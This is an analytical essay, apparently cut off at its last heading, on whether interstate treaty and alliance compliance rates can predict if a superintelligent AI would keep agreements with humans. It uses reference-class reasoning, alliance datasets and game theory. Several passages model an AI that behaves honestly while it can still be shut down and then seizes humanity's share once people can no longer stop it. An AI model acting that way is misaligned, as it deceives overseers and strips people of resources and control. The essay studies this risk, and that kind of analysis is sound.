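# Can treaty compliance rates between states tell us whether a superintelligent AI would keep its agreements with humans?

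## What is the reference-class problem for human–AI agreements?

States make promises to one another in treaties and alliances, and no world government forces them to keep those promises. Political scientists have counted how often states do keep them and calculated compliance rates. A compliance rate is the share of times a party did what its agreement required, out of all the times the agreement required something.

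A separate literature asks what would happen if people built a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans, individually and collectively, at nearly every task that matters for power. One idea in that literature is to strike a bargain with such a system. Nobody has ever dealt with a superintelligence, so people trying to judge how likely it would be to keep its side may look at the record of something similar. States seem similar because they are powerful, have their own aims, and sign agreements that no court can reliably enforce. People might therefore be inclined to use the share of commitments that states keep as an estimate of a superintelligence's reliability.

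Few authors put this inference in numbers; writers on AI tend to cite particular treaties rather than count them. Reconstructed, it is a statistical syllogism, an argument from a proportion in a class to one member of the class:

1. On a share r of the occasions when an agreement required something of a state, the state did it.
2. An agreement with humanity will require something of a superintelligence.
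3. So the probability that the superintelligence does it is r.

As it stands, the argument does not go through. "Most flights land safely" supports a conclusion about tonight's flight because tonight's flight is a flight. A superintelligence is not a state. One can repair the argument by widening the class to, say, powerful parties with no enforcer above them. The superintelligence now belongs to the class, but nobody has measured the rate for that class. If a fraction w of its occasions involve states, the rate for the whole class is

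w × (rate for states) + (1 − w) × (rate for everyone else),

and the political scientists' data bear only on the rate for states, while the superintelligence falls among everyone else. To carry the figure across, one has to judge that states and superintelligences are exchangeable, that is, alike enough that swapping one for the other makes no difference to the probabilities. Nothing in the count of kept treaties supports that judgement. And "powerful parties with no enforcer above them" was only one way of widening the class among many.

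### Venn's patient and Reichenbach's advice

The English logician John Venn described the underlying difficulty in the nineteenth century. He asked how one would work out the chance that an imagined man of fifty, John Smith, would live to sixty-one. One could count how many men of fifty live that long, but Smith may also have consumption (tuberculosis) and come from a northern climate, and each of these attributes puts him in another class with its own death rate. In Venn's illustrative figures, 98 in 100 men aged thirty live another year, compared with 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 men with cancer. A man of thirty who lives in India and has cancer belongs to all three classes. The reference-class problem is that one case belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and the frequencies alone don't determine which class to use.

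Venn thought the problem was mild when the classes nest inside one another, as animals, mammals and men do. A narrower class resembles the case more closely, so one can keep narrowing until going further would leave too few instances to give a stable figure. He thought the problem was much worse when the classes merely overlap. Suppose nine in ten Englishmen suffer from living in Madeira and nine in ten consumptives benefit from it. These figures don't settle whether a consumptive Englishman should go, because they are consistent with nearly all consumptive Englishmen dying there and also with nearly all recovering. Venn granted that in practice one would go by the man's consumption rather than his nationality, since it has more to do with health, but he pointed out that this judgment relies on medical knowledge that the figures don't contain.

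Hans Reichenbach, who named the reference-class problem, took all probabilities to be frequencies in some class. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he considered the probability of a single case "fictive", a shorthand for how often that kind of case occurs. He advised choosing the narrowest class for which there are adequate statistics. The encyclopedia's entry calls this advice "of no help" and asks why astrological theories should or should not be included in the class used to judge general relativity. This criticism is perhaps too harsh for life insurance, where classes based on age, illness and occupation work well enough, but it is fair for cases where people disagree about what resembles what. Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that every account of probability faces the difficulty. If he is right, giving up Reichenbach's theory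 does not avoid it.

Insurers also have the advantage of making many predictions at once. Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning* that purely statistical tools can efficiently minimize the reference-class problem across many predictions but cannot solve it for a single individual. A first agreement with a superintelligence is a single case, with no other such agreements over which errors could average out.

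### An empty class, and its neighbours

Reichenbach's advice fails here because the narrowest class that fits, agreements between humans and superintelligences, has no members. He defined probabilities only relative to non-empty classes, so on his account there is no frequency to consult.

The rule of succession can still produce a number. It puts the chance that an event will recur, after it has happened m times without fail, at (m + 1)/(m + 2). With m = 0 the chance is one half, but the rule gives that answer for any event without a record. Venn dismissed the rule even at m = 1. The economist and logician William Stanley Jevons had reasoned that a person who sees a shark for the first time, accompanied by a pilot fish, should give odds of 2 to 1 that the next shark will have one too. Venn asked what would count as the same thing happening again, and whether that depended on the species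 of shark, the ocean, the season or how far ahead the fish swims. People who had seen a superintelligence keep one promise would likewise have to decide whether keeping the next one would count as the same thing happening again.

The class of agreements between humans and superintelligent AI has no members, so a forecaster has to use a broader class that does. There are several to choose from, and each keeps only some features of the case.

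One possible reference class is agreements that no third party enforces. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) places humans and AI in "a world of statelessness", where no third party constrains the AI's misbehaviour, and argues that the AI, like other strong parties, would treat humans according to the incentives it faces. On this description, treaties between states look like the right comparison, although the paper does not draw on compliance rates.

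Another possible reference class is agreements between parties with unequal power. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares cite the deals that Native American tribes made with European colonists. The Europeans broke some of these deals once the tribes could no longer resist. They add in a note that in other cases a European faction mostly kept its deal. Even this narrower class has a mixed record, and two well-known outcomes are too few to establish a compliance rate.

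The reference class can also come from outside human politics. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) first considers successful negotiations between human groups and collaborations between species, which it says generally work because both sides gain enough. It then suggests that invasive species may be a more apt analogy, since developers design AI systems to do what humans have traditionally done and so to occupy the human niche. This moves the comparison from a class with many successes to one with a grim record for the native species. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, observes that the best-known lasting relationships between very unequal partners are those of mitochondria with their host cells and of domesticated species with their keepers. In both, the stronger partner gained much control over the weaker.

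None of these classes contains another, so, as with the consumptive Englishman, we cannot decide between them by choosing the narrowest. Someone who prefers the treaty record to the record of invasive species is claiming that the absence of an enforcer matters more to promise-keeping than competition for a niche does. That may well be true, but it is a claim about causes, like the claim about lungs, and it needs its own argument.

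### The promise at issue

Suppose an AI promises to leave humanity a fixed share of the available resources and to let people govern themselves within that share. The promise has no end date, and the AI has to keep it after becoming superintelligent.

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar deal. They imagine an AI that is indifferent to human preferences but still young enough for people to shut down. People let it grow into a superintelligence, and in return it agrees to devote a significant fraction of the universe's resources to a future that humanity would consider wonderful. Yudkowsky and Soares think the AI would not keep the agreement.

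In Mohseni's model, humans hold a share x of one unit of resources and the AI holds 1 − x. The AI keeps the resource part of the promise as long as x does not fall below the agreed figure. Self-government is a separate term that x does not capture, since people could hold their full share under close supervision. The parties are the human population and all the AI systems in use, including copies and variants of the same model. Mohseni reads each population's preferences from what its members reliably do and makes no claim about inner states. "Keeping a promise" can be understood in the same way, so that the AI complies if its conduct matches the terms, whatever produces that conduct.

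An AI could comply in this sense and still leave humans worse off. In Mohseni's computations, the human payoff from a share x of resources is 1 − e^(−sx), where s is the productivity of resources in human hands. Before AI, humans have everything (x = 1) and s is 1, so they are at least as well off afterward if their share is at least 1/s. If AI made resources ten times as productive, a tenth of them would be enough. An AI that promised a twentieth and delivered it would have a perfect compliance record, but people would be worse off than if they had never built it.

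It is also easy to confuse whether the AI would comply with whether humans would. *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explores deals in which developers hope to get safety-increasing work from an early misaligned AI that may have hidden its misalignment. Such an AI would have reason to ask whether humans would keep their side of the deal. Human compliance matters for the running example only if it changes what the AI later does.

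The other question is whether states would comply with treaties about AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) offers draft text for a treaty that major governments could adopt to prevent anyone from building a superintelligence. It draws on precedents such as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspections. The interstate compliance rates apply fairly directly here because the parties are states. An AI treaty may not resemble the treaties in the data, but this is Venn's mild difficulty of deciding how far to narrow a class that already contains the case. The fact that the rates apply to treaties between states is no reason to apply them to an agreement with a superintelligence.

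### What the three positions claim

Let p be the probability that the AI keeps its promise on any one occasion when the promise applies, and let r be a compliance rate for states, also measured per occasion. The chance that the AI never breaks the promise could be far lower than p. If p were 0.9 each year and the years were independent, the AI would have about a 0.5% chance of keeping the promise for fifty years. We need to separate three claims about how r bears on p.

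- The rates are an upper bound if p ≤ r. A superintelligence would be at most as reliable as states are. This is compatible with p being zero.
- The rates are a lower bound if p ≥ r. A superintelligence would be at least as reliable as states are, and perhaps perfectly reliable.
- The rates give no informative prior if learning r should leave one's estimate of p where it was. A prior is the probability one assigns before considering evidence specific to the case. On this view, a person who discovered that states keep 90 percent of their commitments, having believed that they keep 30 percent, would have no reason to revise that probability for the AI in either direction.

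The claim that p = r combines both bounds, p ≥ r and p ≤ r, so it is stronger than either bound alone. A person can accept one bound and still think there is no hope of estimating p from r.

The claim that the rates give no informative prior does not imply that p is one half or that p is low. Somebody could consider the treaty record irrelevant and still be almost certain, for reasons unrelated to states, that a superintelligence would break its promise. That person would expect p to be below r but would not be treating r as a bound, because the expectation does not rest on r. On an intermediate view, the rates might shift an estimate of p slightly up or down without setting an upper or lower bound on it.

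Either bound needs a reason to think that the differences between states and a superintelligence all push compliance in one direction, or that those pushing that way outweigh the rest. It also needs monotonicity, the assumption that moving a condition further in one direction never reverses its effect on compliance. Four differences matter most: repeated play, enforceability, internal structure and the capability gap. States usually expect to deal with one another again, while a superintelligence might not expect to need humans again. Parties to a treaty may be able to penalize a breach, but humans may or may not be able to penalize a superintelligence. A state acts through governments, legislatures and officials that change over time, while an AI may consist of copies, variants and successors of one system. The gap in capability between a superintelligence and humanity may also be larger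 than any on record between two states.

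## What do the interstate compliance rates measure?

Published estimates of how often states keep their commitments range from about 14% to about 75%, depending on which years, promises and conduct the researchers counted, so there is no single figure for r. These estimates all come from military alliances, where counting is fairly easy because a treaty usually names something a state must do if war breaks out, and historians know which wars broke out and who fought in them. None of this research concerns AI, so one has to use the researchers' counting methods to work out what it implies for an agreement with a superintelligence.

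### How researchers score a promise

*Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023), a report for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, sets out the method behind the main recent estimates. Political scientists define an alliance as a written agreement in which at least two independent states promise to help each other in a military conflict, to stay neutral in one, not to fight each other, or to consult in a crisis. This definition is broader than everyday usage. It includes the 1939 pact in which Germany and the Soviet Union promised not to attack each other, which Germany broke two years later when it invaded the Soviet Union.

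The researchers start from a list of wars. For each state at war, they look up its alliances and check whether the war met each treaty's conditions. If it did, the war counts as a performance opportunity, an event that activates an obligation and so tests it. One war can activate several alliances, and the data count each as a separate case.

Next they score whether the ally kept its promise. It did if it fought beside its partner or stayed neutral as promised, or if it fought beside a partner to whom it had promised only neutrality. It broke its promise if it fought against its partner, or if it stayed out of the war after promising to fight. *Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, 2018) took its thresholds from an existing dataset of wars. In that dataset, a war has at least 500 battle deaths within twelve months, and a participant is a state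 that loses at least 100 soldiers or contributes at least 1,000 troops. An ally that promised to fight, sent 900 troops and lost 50 of them would count as having broken its promise.

The resulting rate is the chance that a state keeps its promise once a war has activated it, not a chance per year. For example, if ten hypothetical non-aggression pacts each run for ten years and two of them end with an attack in the tenth year, the compliance rate is 80% when counted by pact and 98% when counted by year. An AI that has promised to leave humanity a share of resources owes that share every day, and the alliance figures don't show how long a period of its conduct should count as one occasion. We therefore can't use them directly to calculate the chance that the AI keeps its promise for fifty years.

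### Why the estimates disagree

The first statistical studies made states look very unreliable. Sabrosky (1980) and Siverson and King (1980) both studied how often states joined their allies in war in the century and a half up to 1965. Storm reports 23% for Siverson and King. For Sabrosky, she gives 27% in her main text and 20% in a footnote. The 27% figure is more likely to be right, because Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, put the earlier findings at about 25%, the average of 27 and 23.

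Leeds, Long and Mitchell found these results puzzling. If allies help only a quarter of the time, it is hard to see why leaders make alliances. They argued that earlier researchers had scored states against promises the states never made. Many treaties apply only to a particular enemy or region, and many don't oblige anyone to fight. Storm gives a later example, SEATO, the Cold War alliance for Southeast Asia. The United States had limited its SEATO obligation to communist aggression, so when India fought Pakistan in 1971, the treaty did not require the United States to help Pakistan, although a separate 1959 agreement did. When Leeds and her co-authors scored each state against its specific obligations, the compliance rate for 1816 to 1945 was 74.5%. The earlier end date may account for part of the rise, but much of it comes from a better definition of keeping a promise.

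Berkemeier and Fuhrmann used the same approach with data extended to 2003 and found compliance rates of 50% for all types of commitment and 41.18% for defence pacts. Storm also cites a rate of 13.95% for defence pacts. She doesn't say which period it covers, but the arithmetic implies that it is the rate from 1945 onward. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data contain 59 tests of defence pacts before 1945 and 43 from 1945 onward. Six out of 43 is 13.95%, and 41.18% of all 102 tests is 42, so states kept their promises in 36 of the 59 earlier tests, or 61%. The 41% rate combines these two very different rates, so it describes neither period well.

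The Cato Institute's *Uncle Sucker*, a paper on the cost of American alliances, also reports a drop after 1945. It cites a recent study in which states honoured 66% of their commitments before the Second World War and 22% after it. The study is probably Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's, since the two rates average 50% if a little under two-thirds of the tests fell in the earlier period. Storm also mentions unpublished work by Leeds and Gigliotti-Labay, who reportedly found that allies intervened alongside their partners 52% of the time between 1816 and 1991.

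The most recent estimate is higher again. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025), in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, updated the data, tried several sets of coding rules, and estimated that states fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances invoked in war over two hundred years. They also calculated reliability both by alliance and by individual ally, which can give quite different results. If four allies owe help and three give it, counting by ally gives three promises kept out of four, but counting by alliance means recording the whole case as either a success or a failure.

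| Study | Period | What counts | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabrosky | 1816–1965 | Joining an ally's war | 27% (20% in Storm's footnote) |
| Siverson and King | 1815–1965 | Joining an ally's war | 23% |
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816–1945 | Specific obligations | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | Specific obligations, all types | 50% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | Defence pacts only | 41.18% |
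| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1945–2003 | Defence pacts only | 13.95% |
| Chiba and colleagues | About 200 years | Alliances invoked by war | About two-thirds |

The figures from 1980 are a poor measure of promise-keeping because they count a state that promised neutrality and stayed neutral as having failed to fight. Choosing between 74.5%, 50% and 14% is harder, since all three come from broadly the same scoring rule and differ mainly in the years and kinds of treaty they include.

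The choice is harder still because the promises differ in content. A defence pact obliges a state to go to war for another state's benefit, perhaps with enormous losses. The AI in the running example promises to leave humanity's share alone and let people govern themselves, which is mostly a promise not to interfere. The closest match in the alliance data is the non-aggression pact, but the pooled rates combine those pacts with promises to fight.

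### The record after 1945

In Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data, the United States did not fulfil a single alliance commitment after 1945. Yet most American alliances from that period lasted, and many governments, including Norway's, have planned their defence around those alliances. Storm takes this mismatch as a reason to examine how the data measure compliance.

She went through the American cases and set aside those in which the United States had no defence obligation, the treaty's conditions weren't met, or the United States was itself the party that needed help. Five tests remained. Two were the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954–55 and 1958, and one was the Bangladesh war of 1971. The other two came from the Football War of 1969 between Honduras and El Salvador, both of which the United States had promised to defend. It could not have fought for one without fighting against the other, so it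 could not have complied in both tests.

In the remaining American cases, it is unclear what the treaty wording required. Almost all US bilateral defence treaties require the United States only to "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes," without specifying a deadline, method or scale. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann read such clauses as a duty to use force. Storm doubts that this is always reasonable, and she would also give credit for arms, bases, joint exercises and limited uses of force, which may stop an attack before a war begins. She suggests measuring reliability in degrees rather than classifying each commitment as kept or broken.

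She has a point, but a looser standard has its own risk. If any gesture of support counts as compliance, states will score well because almost nothing counts as a violation. An agreement with a superintelligence would face the same trade-off. A promise of a fixed share of resources would be fairly easy to check, at least in principle. A promise to "let people govern themselves" is closer to the American treaty language, but two honest observers could disagree about whether an AI that advised every government on earth was keeping it.

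Storm's other main criticism is that many alliances were never tested. War tested 53% of the 104 defence alliances in force at some time between 1816 and 1944, but only 19% of the 178 in force between 1945 and 2003. Wars between states had become rarer, and the method excludes other kinds of conflict. It leaves out the attacks of 11 September 2001, for instance, because the attackers were not a state, even though those are the only attacks that have led NATO to invoke its mutual-defence clause.

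We can roughly gauge how much this matters by asking what the untested alliances might have done. We take 14% as the rate among the 19% of alliances that war tested after 1945. If every untested alliance would have failed, the rate for all alliances would be about 3% (0.19 × 0.14). If every untested alliance would have held, it would be about 84% (0.19 × 0.14 + 0.81). The same calculation for the earlier period, with 53% tested and a rate of 61%, gives a range from 32% to 79%. This range lies entirely inside the first, so the data are compatible with alliances having become much less reliable after 1945, and also with their having become slightly more reliable. The extremes are implausible, but ruling them out requires a view about the untested alliances, which the compliance rate doesn't provide.

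The 43 tests after 1945 also provide less information than 43 independent tests would, because one war can activate several alliances at once. Even if they were independent, six successes would be consistent with an underlying rate anywhere from about 7% to 27% (95% confidence interval). Chiba and colleagues likewise find lower reliability after 1945, especially among multilateral alliances, but they trace the low multilateral figure to a small number of closely related cases. They don't dismiss the decline for that reason, and they leave its causes to future research. Still, using 14% as the modern rate at which states keep their word means relying on a handful of episodes.

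### Which promises states break

An average compliance rate can hide large differences between kinds of state, and these differences are more useful for the AI question than the average. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (Leeds 2003) examines which alliance commitments states kept and which they broke in wartime between 1816 and 1944. States kept their commitments about 75% of the time, and Leeds set out to explain why they broke the rest.

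She began from an argument in earlier formal models that leaders have to give something up to form an alliance, so those who form one probably intend to keep it. Violations should then come mainly from states that lose little by breaking their word and states whose circumstances have changed since they signed. Her data fitted this account. Violation was more likely when a state's power or its policymaking institutions had changed since the alliance began. It was also more likely among major powers and nondemocratic states, which she argues suffer less from reneging. However, *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, from the University of California research institute IGCC, reports research that attributes alliance reliability to strategic circumstances rather than domestic institutions.

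*Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation*, a later article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports that changes in military capability, whether gains or losses, are among the strongest predictors of violation in wartime. A state may abandon its allies because it has become too weak to help them, but growing stronger can also give it new options and new reasons to want out of an old bargain.

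In the running example, the AI makes its promise while people can still shut it down and has to keep it after becoming superintelligent. By then it would be the most powerful party to the agreement, and its power would have grown enormously since it signed. Somebody who knew only that the promisor was a state might reasonably start from 75%, but should start lower on learning that it was a major power whose strength had grown sharply since signing. So even a person who thinks states are a good reference class for a superintelligence shouldn't use the overall average. We can't work out how much lower to go from Leeds's results, because they concern shifts in power among states between 1816 and 1944, and none of those states became more powerful than all the others combined.

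### States choose what to sign

The states that sign an agreement are rarely a random sample of those that could have, and existing agreements are not a random sample of possible agreements. This can produce a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the observed cases differ systematically from the rest.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom made the best-known version of this argument in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996). They argued that states often comply because their treaties ask for little more than the states would have done anyway. For example, a treaty that obliges countries to cut tariffs they already planned to cut will have an excellent compliance record. The three were responding to scholars who took high compliance as a sign that treaties work well without much enforcement.

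Suppose, using invented numbers, that states could make 100 agreements, and would keep 95% of the 60 easy ones and 30% of the 40 hard ones. If they signed all 100, they would keep 57 easy agreements and 12 hard ones, for a compliance rate of 69%. Now suppose they foresee the difficulty and sign all the easy agreements but only 10 of the hard ones. They would keep 57 easy agreements and 3 hard ones, or 60 out of 70. The observed rate would rise to 86%, although no state had become more trustworthy.

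In general, if there are nᵢ possible agreements of type i, states would keep a fraction rᵢ of them, and a fraction qᵢ of them end up in the data, then

observed rate = Σ nᵢqᵢrᵢ ÷ Σ nᵢqᵢ,

while the rate for all possible agreements is Σ nᵢrᵢ ÷ Σ nᵢ. The two agree if every type is equally likely to enter the data. They come apart when the types that states are more likely to keep are also more likely, or less likely, to be there.

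It is hard to tell how strong this effect is in practice. The clearest dispute concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement, under which governments promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that accepted this obligation tended to honour it, and concluded that the commitment constrained them. Jana von Stein, in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), argued that these governments differed from the rest in ways Simmons had not measured. When von Stein used a statistical model to adjust for those differences, the commitment appeared to have little effect of its own. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year that a treaty can both attract governments that are likely to comply and hold them to it when they are tempted to break it. They also objected to the assumptions in von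 Stein's model, and still found an effect after matching governments that had accepted the obligation with similar governments that had not.

Simmons and Hopkins are right that evidence of screening is not evidence against constraint. But matching can only make governments similar in the respects that somebody has measured, so it can't fully address the worry about unmeasured differences. The dispute matters for forecasting because the 86% in the example is a good forecast for the next treaty that states choose to sign under the same conditions, but a bad one for a hard agreement, where the right figure is 30%. We also can't tell from the 86% whether the promise changed anyone's conduct.

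An agreement with a superintelligence would be easy to keep if the AI already cared about human welfare, but then the promise would add little. If the AI is indifferent to people, as in the deal that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine, leaving them their share is a permanent loss with no obvious return, and the agreement looks hard to keep. There is also less reason to expect the AI to decline an agreement it might not honour. A state with such doubts about an alliance can often stay out and carry on as before, but an AI that people will shut down unless it promises has a strong reason to promise regardless of what it intends to do later. If so, the record of agreements that states freely chose to sign would overstate how reliably the AI would keep its own.

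### Attackers choose what to test

An alliance enters the data only after someone starts a war. *Alliances and Conflict, or Conflict and Alliances?* (2019) cites Alastair Smith's work from the 1990s for the point that an ally's perceived reliability may influence an aggressor's decision to attack. A state that expects its target's ally to fight may decide not to attack, so an alliance that would have held is never counted. Alliances that look unreliable invite attacks, and some of them then fail and are counted.

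Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 70 alliances are 90% reliable and 30 are 20% reliable. If all of them were tested by war, the allies would keep 63 + 6 promises, for a true rate of 69%. But attackers test only 10% of the reliable alliances (7) and 50% of the unreliable ones (15). The expected number of promises kept is 6.3 + 3, or 9.3 out of 22 tests, for an observed rate of 42%. In the signing example, the same true rate of 69% produced an observed rate of 86%.

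Storm thinks this may help explain the very low figure for recent defence pacts, and Berkemeier and Fuhrmann acknowledge the problem. They observe that major powers are scarce in their data and that many of the tests involve fairly weak states, and conjecture that nuclear weapons deter attacks on the strongest states. Storm also cites Kuo, who argues that alliances that don't face war tend to contain more democracies and more trade between members. The shortage of major powers is a particular problem for the AI question because they are presumably the states closest to a superintelligence in strength, and there is little modern evidence of whether they keep their promises in war.

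But testing does not have to lower the observed rate, because an attacker's challenge enters these data only if it grows into a war. *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation* presents evidence that unreliable alliances are more likely to face disputes but that their disputes are the least likely to escalate. Perhaps a state that expects its ally to desert it gives way early. In the earlier example, attackers challenge 7 reliable and 15 doubtful alliances. If half of the disputes over reliable alliances become wars but only a tenth of those over doubtful ones do, 5% of all alliances of each kind reach war. The effects of challenge and escalation then cancel, and the observed rate returns to 69%. If a fifth of the disputes over doubtful alliances became wars, the rate would be 58%. If fewer than a tenth did, it would overstate how reliable alliances are.

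Selection also has limits as an explanation. The observed rate is an average over the alliances that war tested, so, chance aside, it can't fall below the rate for the least reliable kind. In the example, no pattern of attacks could push it under 20%. If 14% is the correct score for defence pacts after 1945, at least some of them were that unreliable, however well the untested ones might have done. Disputing this conclusion takes more than an appeal to deterrence. It requires arguing that the scoring is too strict, using Storm's objections about vague treaties and support short of war.

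Ideally, a researcher would estimate each alliance's reliability separately and use it to correct for which alliances are signed and which are tested. *Alliances and Conflict, or Conflict and Alliances?* explains why this is difficult. Perceived reliability may affect both whether two states form an alliance and whether a third state attacks them. Researchers have tried to measure reliability by counting an ally's past failures, but much of it depends on factors that are hard to observe, such as the ally's stake in the particular conflict and the domestic constraints on its leaders. Past failures also appear only in alliances that were signed and then tested, so the measure is subject to the same selection the researcher wants to correct.

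Even a perfect correction would leave a difference between defence pacts and the running example of an AI's promise to leave humanity its share. A defence pact is tested by an outside attacker, who chooses when to attack partly by guessing what the ally will do. The AI's promise involves no outside attacker and would be tested whenever taking humanity's share became worthwhile, and the AI could decide for itself when that was.

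## Would repeated dealings or enforcement hold a superintelligence to an agreement?

States often keep agreements that no court enforces, because they expect to need one another again. A government that cheats a trading partner this year may lose the trade in every later year, and that prospect can deter it from cheating. Game theorists call such an agreement self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps it because it does better by keeping it than by breaking it. An agreement with a superintelligence would be self-enforcing only if the AI stood to lose more afterward than it gained by breaking the agreement.

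### Patience and punishment

Suppose a party receives a payoff of c in each period it keeps its word. If it breaks its word, it receives a payoff of b once and a payoff of p in every later period. The party values a payoff one period away at δ times the same payoff today. This discount factor, δ, is between 0 and 1 and is higher for more patient parties.

Keeping the agreement forever is worth c + δc + δ²c and so on, which adds up to c/(1 − δ). Breaking it now is worth b + δp/(1 − δ). Keeping is at least as good when

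c/(1 − δ) ≥ b + δp/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by 1 − δ and rearranging gives δ(b − p) ≥ b − c. As long as b is greater than p, the party therefore keeps its word when

δ ≥ (b − c)/(b − p).

Take a state with b = 10, c = 6 and p = 2. The threshold is 4/8, or 0.5, so the state keeps its word if it values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's. Suppose instead that the other party can barely punish a breach, and p is 5.9. The threshold rises to 4/4.1, or about 0.98. If p is 6, the state loses nothing later by cheating, so the threshold is 1 and no discount factor below 1 is enough to make it comply.

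The more patient a party is, the smaller the lasting punishment needed to hold it to an agreement, though some punishment is still necessary. With a discount factor of 0.99, the condition holds for any p up to about 5.96. A lasting loss of 0.04 per period, less than 1% of the agreement's payoff per period, would then outweigh an immediate gain of 4. An AI that could run indefinitely might well be that patient. Someone who hopes for a self-enforcing agreement therefore needs to show only that humans could impose a small loss that a superintelligence could never escape, not that they could hurt it badly.

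A breach may instead bring a lasting gain. In the running example, the AI promises to leave humanity a share of the available resources, and if it seizes that share, it can keep it. Suppose all the resources together yield 10 per period and humanity's share is a tenth, so the AI gets 9 by keeping its promise. If it can seize the rest without any loss, it gets 10 in every period from then on, and no discount factor δ makes keeping the promise worthwhile. If the seizure reduces the AI's payoff to 4 in the period when it strikes, it keeps its promise when 9 ≥ 4(1 − δ) + 10δ, or δ ≤ 5/6, so a sufficiently patient AI would break it. Patience is therefore a reason to expect a superintelligence to be more reliable than states only if cheating would leave it worse off in the long run.

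If states behaved as in this model, a compliance rate would be the share of occasions on which the condition held. Alliance researchers see whether states complied but not the payoffs behind the decision, so a rate of 75% could come from patient states or from severe punishments. This difference matters a great deal for a superintelligence, which may be extremely patient and almost impossible to punish.

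### The last round

For repeated play to sustain cooperation, the players must also expect to meet again. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explain this with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two prisoners each serve two years if both stay silent (cooperate) and three years if both inform (defect). If only one informs, the informer serves one year and the other serves four. Each prisoner does better by informing, whatever the other does, yet both would prefer both staying silent to both informing.

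If the same two players meet many times, each can punish the other's defection in the next round, so both can do better by cooperating. But if they know they will meet exactly ten times, nobody can punish a defection in the tenth round, so both defect. Nothing they do in the ninth round can change that, so they defect in the ninth as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. It doesn't apply when the players don't know which round will be the last. This is one reason why states, which rarely know when they will stop needing each other, can cooperate for a long time.

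Yudkowsky and Soares accept that real dealings seldom have a known final round, but they argue that the end is sometimes obvious, as when one side becomes strong enough to betray the other with no realistic chance of retaliation. They say the European powers that broke their deals with Native American tribes were, from their own point of view, in the last round.

The discount factor can include the chance that a party will stop needing the other side. If a party values next period's payoff at 0.99 of today's, and there is a 90% chance that it will still need the other side by then, its effective discount factor is about 0.89. That meets a threshold of 0.5 but not one of 0.98. Once the party is sure it no longer needs the other side, its effective discount factor is zero.

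In the running example, people do their part first, by letting the AI grow, and the AI does nearly all of its part after this point, when people can no longer stop it. Splitting the bargain into small steps would help for a while. For instance, people could release computing power in stages and stop if the AI failed to deliver at any stage. But the AI's promise to leave humanity its share would still come due after the final stage.

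Good early conduct wouldn't be strong evidence of good later conduct either. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a post from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, discusses commitments between AI systems and argues that where stakes rise over time, most agents would prefer to be honest while the stakes are low, whatever they intend to do later. A reader commenting on the post gives two replies. The first is that early dealings could steer the parties toward a world in which many small interactions decide important matters. The second is that if low-stakes honesty came to count for little, fewer dishonest agents would bother with it, which would make it better evidence again. The second reply works only if the AI has to give something up to be honest. An AI that people can still shut down may lose least by being honest, whatever it plans to do later.

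### Would other AIs be watching?

A shopkeeper may give a tourist the right change, even though they will never meet again, because other customers are watching. Similarly, if breaking a promise to humans damaged an AI's dealings with others, it would still have future dealings at stake in its last round with humanity. In the formula, this loss lowers p. If humans can impose no loss, p is 6. If other parties would respond to a broken promise by withholding trade worth 1 per period, p falls to 5 and the threshold falls from 1 to 0.8.

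Political scientists disagree about whether allies judge a state's reliability by how it treats its other allies, a dispute Iain Henry sets out in *What Allies Want* (2020). Deterrence theorists hold that disloyalty to one ally makes the others doubt a state's word, and President Lyndon Johnson argued similarly when he defended the war in Vietnam. Jonathan Mercer, a sceptic, argues that allies attribute a state's loyalty to circumstances and its disloyalty to character. In his view, a state therefore gets little credit for loyalty, and even a disloyal act doesn't always lead its allies to expect another.

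Henry rejects both views. He thinks allies watch how a state treats its other allies for signs that its interests match their own. His evidence comes from archives on the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–55. American officials feared that pressuring the Nationalist Chinese government on Taiwan would make them look disloyal, but most American allies encouraged Washington to make that government withdraw from disputed territories to reduce the risk of war. The crisis shows that allies sometimes want a state to let another ally down, though one case can't establish how reputations work in general. The statistical studies that Henry cites, by Gibler in 2008 and by Crescenzi and colleagues in 2012, concern how alliances form rather than how existing allies react.

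Other AIs might not hold a superintelligence to its word. To do so, they would have to exist, learn of the breach, object to it, and have something the superintelligence wants that they could withhold. A weaker AI might object, since a superintelligence that robbed humans once they were helpless could do the same to it. But an AI that wanted part of humanity's share for itself might welcome the breach, much as American allies welcomed pressure on Taiwan.

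Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI might keep its promises only to parties that can tell promise-keepers from promise-breakers, like a used-car salesman who is honest in front of mechanics. If other AIs could inspect the superintelligence and humans couldn't, those AIs would learn little about how it would treat them from seeing it betray humans.

### Retaliation and courts

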